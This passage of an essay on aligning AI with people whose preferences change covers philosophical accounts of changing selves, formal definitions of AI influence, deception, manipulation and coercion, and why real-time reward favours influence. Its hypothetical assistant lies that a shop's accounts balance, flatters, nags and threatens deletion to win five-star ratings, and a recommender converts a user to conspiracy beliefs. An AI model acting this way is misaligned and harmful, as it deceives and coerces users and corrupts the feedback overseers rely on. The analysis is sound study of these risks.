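The other shortcut is to assume that Bob has a "true" reward function, which his shifting evaluations express imperfectly. Carroll and colleagues reply that this function would have to combine the evaluations of all his different selves correctly. Assuming that it exists therefore means assuming that a correct U(ξ) exists, which is the point in dispute.

A person's unbiased preferences would also be very hard to find. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases, so an engineer has to add assumptions about how people go wrong. Finding a person free of bias is no easier. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, but that observer had to be omniscient and able to imagine everything vividly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is based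 on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, has a similar difficulty. Carroll and colleagues add that even perfect learning might find a different true reward function for each cognitive state.

These are reasons to doubt that engineers could find the true function, and they don't prove that there isn't one. A philosophical version of the idea is harder to dismiss. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses the view that some things are objectively more valuable than others, and that a change in someone's values is really a change in their beliefs about this. He gives the example of Effie, who is twenty and may join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is worth 9 and that it is worth 1, so she values it at 5, the same as civilian life. By the age of thirty she will be 90% confident of one of these figures, and will value soldiering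 at

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

She can't tell which, and the average of the two is 5. Effie's present evaluation therefore already reflects her future ones, and her present and future selves do not conflict.

This works because Effie doesn't know which way she will change. Pettigrew contrasts her with Fernando, whose pension scheme lets him make a binding decision now to give 10% of his pension to charity once he retires. Fernando would like to do so, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. He should adopt that preference now if he regards his older self as better informed, but not if he thinks age will merely make him less generous to strangers.

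An AI that plans to show Bob conspiracy content can predict exactly what he will come to believe, but that prediction gives him no reason to start valuing the content now. Deferring to a future self makes sense only when the change comes from learning something, so even someone who believes in objective values must decide which changes count as learning before deferring.

People also have preferences about their preferences, and perhaps those could determine which self does the scoring. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. Tired Diana may similarly wish that she felt like exercising. Pettigrew has two objections to relying on these higher-order preferences. First, they can change too, so that each self endorses its own values, and appealing to third-order preferences then starts a regress. Second, when someone's higher-order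 and lower-order preferences conflict, it isn't obvious why the higher-order one should take priority. A person who finds that two of their beliefs are inconsistent can give up either, and Giang could likewise resolve his conflict by giving up his wish to value seriousness less.

### Present aims, self-interest and later selves

Philosophers were debating changing preferences long before AI alignment research began. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contrasts two theories of what it is rational to do. Under the *present-aim theory*, a person should do what best achieves the aims they have now. Under the *self-interest theory*, they should do what is best for them over their whole life, even if it conflicts with what they want now.

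Fernando should accept the pension offer under the present-aim theory, since charity is what he cares about today. Carroll and colleagues consider this theory roughly equivalent to scoring the whole run by the person's initial reward function. They find the self-interest theory harder to translate, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify whose idea of the best to use. If the older Fernando's preferences partly determine what is good for him, applying the theory requires first deciding whose preferences count, which the theory was supposed to settle.

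Parfit thought the self-interest theory was unstable because it makes reasons depend on who someone is, since my pain gives me a special reason to avoid it, but not also on what time it is. He also doubted that anyone could evaluate their life from no particular time, because people always evaluate it at some moment within it. An AI assistant might be better placed to do so, but it would still need to know how to combine the evaluations it collected.

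One of Parfit's cases puts another person in roughly the assistant's position. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Years later, he changes his mind and asks her to revoke it. Many readers feel that she owes something to the young man he used to be, who can no longer release her from the promise.

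The case draws on the view that the connection between a person now and a person later is a matter of degree, although Parfit (1973) observes in *Later selves and moral principles* that most of us seem to believe any future person must be either us or someone else. If it is a matter of degree, the nobleman at forty-five may be only partly the man who signed. This could be a reason to give natural Bob more say than influenced Bob, who has less in common with the man who first opened the app. But the same reasoning would discount the opinion of someone who had recovered from an addiction and no longer recognised their former self, so distance from an earlier self can't be enough to make influenced Bob's opinion suspect.

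### Asking the people one might become

In his 2006 paper "Prudence for Changing Selves", Krister Bykvist argued that we should judge such choices by asking how each person we could become would evaluate the world in which they find themselves, rather than by judging from the standpoint of a single time.

Both worlds pass for Bob, because natural Bob is pleased if the AI does nothing and influenced Bob is pleased if it shows the content. Both worlds fail in another of Pettigrew's examples, in which Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel and will regret either choice. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will think the book bad and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

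Approval and regret therefore can't settle these cases unless we also compare their strength. Influenced Bob's +300 is greater than natural Bob's +30, which would favour the conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues object that Bykvist's approach assumes we can trust future selves' opinions, which is questionable if someone may have interfered with them. Bykvist was writing about prudence, where the person who chooses is also the person who changes, so he didn't need to consider a third party that could create the approval it was seeking.

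### Transformative experience

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether we can know enough about our future selves to consult them. *Experience Transformation and Imagination* quotes her two definitions. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes you deeply, for instance by altering what you care about. Having a first child may be both. A prospective parent can't know what the experience will be like, and so can't assign it a value in the usual way. By the time they can judge it, their values may also have changed.

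Paul's argument applies only to some decisions. In an online exchange, *Transformative experiences* (2015), a critic pointed out that many childless people have spent time with younger siblings, nieces and nephews, and that parents of one or two children have a fair idea of what another would involve. Paul agreed that not all decisions are transformative, and said she concentrates on the first child because matters are less clear with later ones. Most of what a recommender system does to its users is much less dramatic than parenthood, and data about other users may predict the effects quite well.

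Paul does think people can choose transformative experiences rationally, but on a different basis. *Choosing to be changed* discusses her proposal that people should make such choices about their own lives based on "revelation". Roughly, they should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. An AI assistant can't easily adopt this proposal as a target, because finding out who a person will become is a much less attractive reason for somebody else to change them than for them to choose the change themselves.

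### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he says that he spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and came to think that he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. In his view, the person should take a weighted average, for each possible future, of the utilities that the selves existing in that future assign to it, with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The person then uses their present beliefs to work out which option has the highest expected value.

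He averages utilities but not beliefs, and the same reasoning applies to committees. If a committee's chair relies on her own well-informed estimate of the facts, the other members have no complaint, since they all want to get the facts right, but they do if she considers only her own wishes.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values better. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity more, and she would then fit that job very slightly better than she would now fit the other. Put some numbers on this. Present Aneri gives conservation 8 and the police 3. In the conservation job she would keep her values and still give it 8, while as a police officer she would come to give police work 9. With equal weights for the present and later selves, the options are worth

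conservation: ½ × 8 + ½ × 8 = 8

police: ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6.

Aneri should go into conservation. Joining the police would score higher only if her present self's weight were below one sixth, because the small gain in fit at the end would then outweigh her reluctance at the start.

The same rule can be applied to Bob's three steps. If the AI never shows the content, he is natural throughout, and all three of his selves value the run at +30. If it always shows the content, he is natural at the start of the first step and influenced at the start of the other two. The natural self values this run at −300 and each influenced self values it at +300. With equal weights, the average is

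(−300 + 300 + 300) ÷ 3 = 100.

No other plan scores higher, so the AI should convert Bob. To prevent this, his first self would need more than 45% of the total weight. A longer run with equal weights would strengthen the incentive to convert him, because more of the Bobs doing the scoring would be ones the AI had influenced.

This objection doesn't quite refute Pettigrew, who was advising people about their own lives. Someone thinking of adopting a child has no reason to fill the future with grateful versions of himself just to justify the choice. The theory also doesn't require equal weights, so one could give little or no weight to selves that result from manipulation. But the outcome would then depend mostly on the weights, and whoever sets them would need an independent way to identify the manipulated selves.

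Averaging also requires a common scale. Dividing influenced Bob's scores by a thousand made no difference when each Bob's total stood alone, but it lowers the average from 100 to about −100, so the AI leaves Bob alone. Someone might object that natural Bob's −100 was not negative enough, and that if conversion is really so bad for him, the penalty should grow with the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may exaggerate his scores to make sure he wins, influenced Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop.

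When natural Bob says how bad it would be to become a happy conspiracy theorist, he has presumably already considered how much that man's happiness should matter, so giving the later self a weight as well may count that happiness twice. And if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices can produce plans they later abandon.

Paul's own objection is that nobody can average in the utility of a self whose experience they can't imagine. Pettigrew answers that a person can treat the unknown utility as one more uncertain fact. If about half of parents report valuing parenthood at 10 and the other half at 2, a prospective parent with no better information can use the average, 6. Paul replies that someone who decides this way isn't choosing authentically, because they have replaced their own understanding of their life with statistics about strangers. She was still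 unconvinced when she reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022.

Pettigrew seems to be right about the calculation, since people often make sensible decisions from other people's reports. Paul's complaint is stronger when an AI does the averaging. A company with records of millions of users could estimate how people like Diana feel after six months of nudges, but Diana could still reasonably object that nobody had asked her.

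### Targets other than preferences

If every way of combining Bob's preferences has trouble with preferences that the AI produced, perhaps satisfying preferences was the wrong aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the *preferentist* approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising their satisfaction, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people. The paper proposes aligning an AI with normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and says that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards.

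This changes how to interpret the data developers already collect. An annotator who picks one of two chatbot answers may be judging which is the better answer, and that may not be the one she or the eventual user would want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses this argument to describe RLHF as aligning models with standards for a particular context. It also objects that these judgements are fixed when developers collect them, while users and the world continue to change.

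Roles explain the contrast between Bob and Diana rather well. We expect a personal trainer to push clients who would prefer to stay on the couch, within limits, and we don't expect a news service to convert its readers. The table of scores leaves out these roles. A designer could still write the resulting standard as a utility function over trajectories, with penalties for breaking the rules of the role, so the disagreement is more about what U(ξ) should contain than about whether to have one.

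It is less clear what happens when people disagree about the role itself, as they do about social media. Negotiation also takes place at a particular time, between people whose views an AI may already have influenced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a public agreement is harder to manipulate than one tired person. That may be true, but it depends on how independent the negotiators are from the systems they regulate.

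Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, think that even the idea of reading off a person's preferences is mistaken. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments that form part of someone's identity to abstract values. People also partly construct their preferences while interacting with others and with technology. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told the chance of survival than when told the chance of death, although the probabilities were identical. Asking Bob to score a conspiracy feed may therefore help create the opinion the score was supposed to measure.

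Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems shape people's preferences. They want a person's values to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge and protected from manipulation, and that leave the person empowered under uncertainty. They don't regard all shaping of preferences as an intrusion. Schools deliberately try to make children fair and tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

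These criteria distinguish the two examples better than the scores did. The trainer supports a goal that Diana may well hold even while she is tired, whereas the conspiracy feed gives Bob beliefs with little basis in evidence. But the criteria can conflict. Someone who leaves a cult may have to give up coherence with their past to see the world more accurately. Requiring that a change be "reflectively endorsed" also leaves open which version of the person should judge it, since influenced Bob may reflect at length and endorse everything that happened to him.

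Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, judges whether a value change is legitimate by how it happens. Values are malleable, and she doesn't think they should stay fixed. She considers a change illegitimate to the extent that it harms the person's ability to intervene in how their own values are changing. A change could therefore be illegitimate even if it led to excellent values, and the old self's dislike of the new values wouldn't by itself make it illegitimate. Her account doesn't require choosing one version of Bob as the judge.

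Her criterion can't be applied to the DR-MDPs of Bob and Diana as they stand, because only the AI can act in them. A modeller would have to specify, for example, whether Diana knows what the AI trainer is trying to do, whether she can tell it to stop, and whether it obeys. A utility function over trajectories could then penalise runs in which the AI weakened Diana's control, even if she ended up fitter.

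It is still hard to say what counts as weakening someone's control. New parents often can't prevent their priorities from changing, yet few people would call the change illegitimate. Bob's case is difficult for the opposite reason, because a conspiracy feed might leave him able to turn it off but make him stop wanting to.

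## When does influence count as deception, manipulation or coercion?

Bob's conspiracy feed changes him, and we can describe that change before judging it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person develops with the AI with how they would have developed without it.

### Influence and influence incentives

The comparison uses an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing at every step. People's moods, beliefs and tastes change anyway, so there are many courses a person's cognitive states could take under this policy, each with some probability. These probabilities make up the person's *natural evolution*. A policy π influences the person if it leads to different probabilities:

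P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

If the AI does nothing, Bob will certainly stay natural, so any policy with some chance of showing him the content influences him. An AI also influences someone if it keeps them from changing their mind when they otherwise would have.

A target U(ξ) creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the person. If U(ξ) gives every run the same number, all policies are optimal, including inaction, so there is no influence incentive. Training might still produce a policy that shows Bob conspiracy content. If U(ξ) instead gives a thousandth of a point for each conspiracy item shown, the only optimal policy is to show one at every step, so there is an influence incentive.

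This definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. A maths tutor that maximises exam results has an influence incentive, because every optimal policy gives the student beliefs she wouldn't otherwise have had. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a system for ordering maths exercises would be useless if it didn't influence students. The definition doesn't distinguish teaching someone from tricking them. It also includes side effects, which are changes in the person that don't improve the AI's score.

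### Influence that is useful to the AI

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a narrower concept that leaves out side effects. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains their conventions. A square stands for a decision by the AI, a diamond for something it maximises, and a circle for any other variable. Solid arrows show what affects what. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the AI knows when it decides.

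In the diagram for a recommender system that maximises clicks, a solid arrow runs from a circle for the user's original opinions to a circle for the system's model of those opinions. A dotted arrow runs from the model to a square for the choice of posts. A solid arrow runs from the square directly to a diamond for clicks, since some posts attract more clicks than others. The choice of posts also affects clicks indirectly, through the user's opinions after reading them.

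The AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions if its effect on them changes its score. More exactly, the incentive exists when, for every optimal policy, the expected score would change if the AI's decision stayed the same but the user had the opinions that some other decision would have produced.

Suppose a political post makes the user angry and gets 8 clicks, while an apolitical post leaves the user calm and gets 6. The system shows the political post, but that post would get only 5 clicks if it left the user as calm as the apolitical one does. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

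Suppose the political post would also get 8 clicks from a calm user. The system still shows it and the user still gets angry, but the anger no longer increases clicks, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. The influence incentive remains if we treat showing the apolitical post as doing nothing.

Both versions have the same diagram. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through the user's opinions to the clicks, but whether there is one depends on the numbers. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule such incentives out. For example, a diagram can rule out an incentive to control the user's original opinions, since no post can change them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including events that an agent can't feasibly bring about.

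Carroll and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an AI that is rewarded only for acting at random. In Bob's world, it would show him conspiracy content half the time. It would often turn him into a believer, so there is an influence incentive, but his beliefs have no effect on the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive. (Strictly, this reward isn't a trajectory utility, because randomness is a property of the policy and not of any one run. The post that gets 8 clicks from everyone shows the same disagreement without this complication.)

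Conversely, an AI can have an instrumental control incentive on a user's mood but no influence incentive. This happens if the AI scores best by doing nothing, because any action would spoil the user's good mood.

The narrower concept is useful for predicting what an AI will learn to aim at. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader one because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless. Some training methods prevent an AI from seeing its influence on people, but it may still influence them.

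### What counts as doing nothing?

The definitions of influence and of an influence incentive both depend on the inaction policy, which is often hard to specify. Social media researchers, for example, have compared recommender systems with a reverse-chronological feed, random posts, a competitor's system and no platform.

Suppose Omar has a 30% chance of becoming more partisan over the next month if he stays off social media, 40% if he sees random posts and 50% if he uses a chronological feed. A new recommender system also gives 50%. If we measure influence by the change in this chance, the recommender has no influence compared with the chronological feed, but it raises his chance by 10 percentage points compared with random posts and by 20 compared with staying off social media. Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as doing nothing in an example where a system can serve news or clickbait,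 and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The starting point also matters. Someone who has relied on a companion chatbot for a year is in a very different position if it stops responding today than if it had never existed.

Using the person's initial state as the baseline would avoid these choices, but then any significant change would count as influence. People change without any AI, and a news service should change what its readers believe. The changes that would happen without an AI aren't always good either. Omar might have become more partisan on his own, and an AI that prevented this would be influencing him.

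### Deception

In this example, developers have trained an AI assistant to get high ratings. Nina runs a shop, and her accounts are £400 out. She asks the assistant to find the error and will rate its work from one to five stars. The assistant fails to find it. If she knew this, she would give it two stars.

The assistant could admit that it failed and show her how to trace the error herself. She would understand bookkeeping better and might give it three stars. Few people would object to this kind of influence. The assistant could also get five stars by falsely telling her that the accounts now balance.

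Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues' "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023) defines deception for cases like this. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An agent S deceives another agent T about a statement if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and it is false;
3. S does not believe it.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour, so an AI doesn't need a mind like ours to have them. Someone believes a statement if they act as though they had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if they had observed that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

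Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows which, and either holds its ground or retreats. An opponent sees only this choice and wants to attack if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for holding when strong or retreating when weak.

An honest defender retreats when it is weak, and the opponent then attacks, so the defender's expected score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A defender that always holds gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, because the opponent then does best to assume the defender is strong. If the opponent were certain never to attack, honesty would score 3 and always holding would still score 2.9, so the defender would switch to honesty. A weak defender therefore holds in order to prevent the attack. This is deception, because the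 opponent acts on the false belief that the defender is strong, and the defender doesn't share that belief.

Likewise, the assistant deceives Nina if it would have told her the truth had five stars been guaranteed. But the behavioural definition of belief oddly implies that the assistant can't deceive her if she always gives five stars, whatever she thinks of the work. Her rating then doesn't depend on whether the accounts balance, so as far as the rating is concerned, she has no belief about them.

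Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition of deception from research on animal signals. It doesn't require belief or intention, which are hard to establish for an AI. An AI's signal is deceptive if the human responds to it in a way that benefits the AI and that would be appropriate if some false claim were true. The benefit can be a higher reward. White lies count, and so does withholding a signal. If the assistant gives Nina a neat summary without mentioning the £400, and she takes the silence to mean that it has solved the problem, it has deceived her.

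The benefit requirement is meant to separate deception from mistakes, but it does so imperfectly. Suppose the assistant has miscalculated, and all its behaviour indicates that it believes the accounts balance. Its report still earns five stars that it wouldn't otherwise have got, so the case meets Kenton and colleagues' conditions, but not Ward and colleagues', because the assistant believes what it reports. Ward and colleagues' definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of deception. Kenton and colleagues' is more useful for finding rewards that favour false reports, since training on ratings can reinforce a lucky mistake just as it reinforces a lie.

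### Manipulation

The assistant could also admit its failure but praise Nina's patience and generosity until giving two stars feels unkind. It may not have caused any false belief. Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and say that no definition of manipulation has general agreement. They describe four things that a definition might include:

- **Incentive.** Influencing the person raises the AI's reward in training. Praise does so if it improves ratings. An AI may fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training.
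- **Intent.** The AI behaves as though it had reasoned or planned how its conduct would affect some objective. One burst of praise during random exploration wouldn't qualify. Praise that reliably appears before a rating, and stops when there is no rating to win, would be evidence of intent.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Nina may take the praise for friendliness.
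- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off. Nina might keep paying for an assistant that can't do her accounts.

A definition that doesn't require intent includes accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI. Intent may also matter legally, since according to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), the Act's prohibition covers manipulative techniques that someone uses "purposefully".

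Deciding whether an action is harmful requires a separate baseline. Carroll, Chan and colleagues quote a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Showing Bob the content harms him if we use natural Bob's scores, but benefits him if we use influenced Bob's. We therefore can't use a definition of manipulation that requires harm to decide whose scores to use, because we have to decide that before we can apply the definition.

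Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't assent has been coerced. There is some evidence that secrecy makes influence more effective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than other participants' beliefs did. The interface also explained the possible harms, so some of this effect may come from that warning.

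But manipulation is sometimes open. The assistant could ask Nina for five stars every few minutes until she gives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging as a manipulative tactic, along with "emotional blackmail", in which someone makes it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship. Nina knows what the assistant is doing and doesn't assent to it, but "coercion" seems too strong for nagging.

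Kenton and colleagues' definition handles this better. A person's response is a product of manipulation if it benefits the AI and has any of three causes: the AI bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the AI pressured them by making things worse for them if they didn't comply, as nagging does. They accept that this definition is very broad and can include a moving story or a joke that depends on a brief false belief.

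Many philosophers prefer to treat manipulation as trickery. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account holds that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the norms for belief, desire or emotion. The assistant's praise fits this account if the assistant is trying to make Nina feel more guilt than a two-star rating deserves. Nagging fits less easily because it need not lead Nina to make a mistake, as it may be sensible for her to give five stars and get back to work.

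### Coercion

Finally, the assistant could tell Nina that it will delete her accounts unless she gives it five stars. Her judgement is unimpaired, and she may rationally comply. The philosopher Allen Wood defines coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* sets out Robert Nozick's account, in which one person coerces another by threatening a consequence that makes an action much less attractive. The threat must be intended to stop the other from doing it, and the other must refrain at least partly because of the threat.

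The assistant coerces Nina under both accounts. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives the real example of ransomware, which locks people out of their own data until they pay. The accounts differ on a search engine that quietly hides every result but one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that it exerts coercive power over users who depend on it, because it controls their options. But the search engine makes no threat, and if users don't know it has hidden anything, "manipulation" seems a better description.

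A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, so identifying coercion also requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the assistant says it will keep looking for the error only if Nina gives it five stars. If it stops, she is no worse off than if it had never existed, but she is worse off than if it had worked normally.

Nozick decides whether a proposal is a threat by comparing it with the normal course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that this test would count a merchant's price increase as a threat because it leaves customers worse off than they were, although the merchant is only making a poorer offer. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues that someone who asks an exorbitant price for a rare book isn't coercing the buyer, who is no worse off than before the offer.

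Alan Wertheimer's answer is more helpful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts several baselines for different purposes, but thinks a moral one is needed to decide whether a proposal is wrongful. On that baseline, the assistant is threatening to withhold something it owes Nina if she has paid for its help, but driving a hard bargain if it has already done everything she was entitled to.

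### What the trajectory must contain

A trajectory utility can penalise this conduct only if the record contains the facts that make it wrong.

| What the assistant does | What it counts as | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Admits failure and teaches Nina to trace the error | Influence only | What she understood before and after |
| Reports that the accounts balance | Deception | The true balance, what the assistant had found, and what Nina believes |
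| Praises her until two stars feels unkind | Manipulation | Her feelings, what caused them, and whether she noticed the attempt |
| Nags her for five stars | Manipulation by pressure | Each request, and whether she wanted it to stop |
| Threatens to delete the accounts | Coercion | The threat, and the options she had without it |
| Offers more work only for five stars | Coercion or a hard bargain | What it already owed her |

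A DR-MDP combines beliefs, moods and preferences in a single θ, so a designer who wants to penalise deception has to record beliefs separately. U(ξ) could then score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. Nina's five stars would count as two, and the assistant would gain nothing from the false report. This scoring wouldn't help against the praise, because Nina already has the facts.

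Coercion, by contrast, may leave Nina's opinion of the work unchanged. She still thinks it deserves two stars but gives five to save her accounts. If U(ξ) uses the stars to measure her opinion, it counts the threat as greatly improving her satisfaction, so the record has to keep her opinion separate from her rating.

The DR-MDP also limits what the person's own scores can express. R_θ(s, a, s′) scores actions and events in the world, but it can't score the change from θ to θ′. Nina can therefore give a low score to flattery as an action, but not to the change it produces in her. The designer would have to add any penalty for such changes to U(ξ).

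Intent is harder to include in the record because it depends on what the AI would have done in other circumstances. Sahbane and colleagues' program for detecting deception examines the whole policy, compares it with an alternative and tests every possible situation. The program works in a one-move game, but the researchers expect it to become intractable in larger problems. A designer could add the assistant's written reasoning to the record, but that reasoning might not show what produced the assistant's behaviour.

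Some threats also don't appear in the record. If everyone knows that the assistant deletes accounts after a low rating, Nina may give five stars without the assistant saying anything. The record then shows a five-star rating and intact accounts, just as it would if she had liked the work.

A utility function over trajectories sometimes can't penalise even influence itself correctly. Suppose that Omar, left alone, is equally likely to end up for or against a new bypass, and that an AI can talk him into either view. A policy of always talking him into supporting the bypass counts as influence, as does a policy of always talking him into opposing it, because each turns an even chance into a certainty. If the AI instead tosses a coin to choose between them, the chances are even again, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition it hasn't influenced him, even though it determined his opinion. No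 trajectory utility can rank the coin toss above both of the other policies, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. A designer who wants to preserve the natural evolution of opinions in this sense has to impose it as a separate constraint on the policy.

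## What happens if each moment is scored by the person as they are then?

Most systems that learn from people have no such constraint. They collect a score at each step from the person as they are at the time, and training pushes up the total. Carroll and colleagues call this target *real-time reward*:

U_RT(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

The number after each θ is the step, so the reward function changes whenever the person does.

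The person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. A woman who hated opera at twenty and loves it at sixty should presumably get opera at sixty. Real-time reward supports this because it depends on what she likes at the time, and it doesn't require a theory of her true preferences. The data are also easy to collect, because people click, skip and complain as they go along.

Bob's case shows the problem. If the AI never shows him conspiracy content, he stays natural and gives every step +10, for a total of 10H. If it always shows the content, natural Bob gives the first step −100 and influenced Bob gives each of the others +100, which makes

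−100 + 100(H − 1).

| Horizon H | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to show the content every time. The first showing lowers the score by 110 points compared with doing nothing. Each later showing raises it by 90, so two are enough to make up for that loss.

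With only one or two steps left, doing nothing is best as long as Bob is natural. If a friend talked him out of his new beliefs just before the end of the run, the AI would leave him alone. It would do so because too little time remains to make up for the loss from changing him, not because of his wishes, since he would object just as much with ten steps left. A system that keeps running and always plans at least three steps ahead never has this reason to leave him alone.

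Diana's scores have the same structure, so an AI trainer that maximizes real-time reward will also nudge her off the couch if there are at least three steps.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of DR-MDPs. The world is deterministic and has finitely many states. The person has two cognitive states and starts in the uninfluenced one. A particular action, available in some state the AI can reach, permanently moves them to the other. If some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step after the influence than any policy can earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward influences the person.

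Two bounds give the idea of the proof. Let g be the best long-run average without influence, and g + d the average after it, with d greater than zero. In a finite world without chance, a long run must keep returning to situations it has already been in, so it consists of loops plus a limited number of other steps. No loop without influence can average more than g, because the AI could repeat that loop forever. Hence

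total without influence ≤ gH + C

total with influence ≥ (g + d)H − D.

C and D don't grow with the horizon. D covers whatever the AI loses while influencing the person. Influence must score higher than no influence once dH is greater than C + D.

For Bob, g = 10, d = 90, C = 0 and D = 200, so influencing him scores higher when 90H > 200, which again means three steps or more. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he becomes natural again as soon as the AI stops influencing him, but the result still holds because under the best policy the AI never stops.

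The gain d can be tiny, because a gain that recurs at every step eventually outweighs any fixed objection. If influencing someone subtracts 200 points once and then adds a tenth of a point per step, the gains make up the loss after 2,000 steps. Someone who looks at a hundred posts a day reaches that number in 20 days.

The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad, and it doesn't apply if influence lowers later scores, as with clickbait that makes readers distrust a feed. It also doesn't limit how a system can influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. Each soup is worth 25 points. A person who likes carrying plates gets one extra point per soup for doing so, and a person who likes carrying onions gets three, because each soup takes three onions. People also grow to like whichever task they do. So if the person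 likes carrying plates, the robot can earn more points by blocking the way to the plates until the person gives up, carries onions and comes to prefer that, all without being deceived.

### A case where every version of the person objects

Bob's two selves disagree about what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which a person's selves agree, but a different action gets the highest real-time reward. They give this case only as numbers, but a story makes it easier to follow.

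At each step, an app can play background music or stay silent. Ivan always prefers silence. But music puts him in a generous mood for the next step, which makes him score everything higher. Silence returns him to his ordinary mood.

| | Silence | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan's score in his ordinary mood | 5 | 0 |
| Ivan's score in his generous mood | 25 | 20 |

Suppose Ivan starts in his ordinary mood and the run lasts three steps. Constant silence earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. The best run under real-time reward is music, music, silence, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The app switches the music off for the last step because a good mood after the run ends doesn't count.

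| | Ordinary Ivan's scores throughout | Generous Ivan's scores throughout | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, silence, silence | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Music, music, silence | 5 | 65 | 45 |

Each version of Ivan thinks the second run is 10 points worse, yet real-time reward gives it three times the score. Constant silence is optimal under both reward functions, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous.

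Carroll and colleagues think that when all of a person's selves agree, an AI should respect that person's own judgement about how to weigh one self against another. They acknowledge that one could instead conclude that agreement isn't enough, and that an AI should sometimes move people into a state where they enjoy life more, but they reject this reading.

### Is it right to add up the scores?

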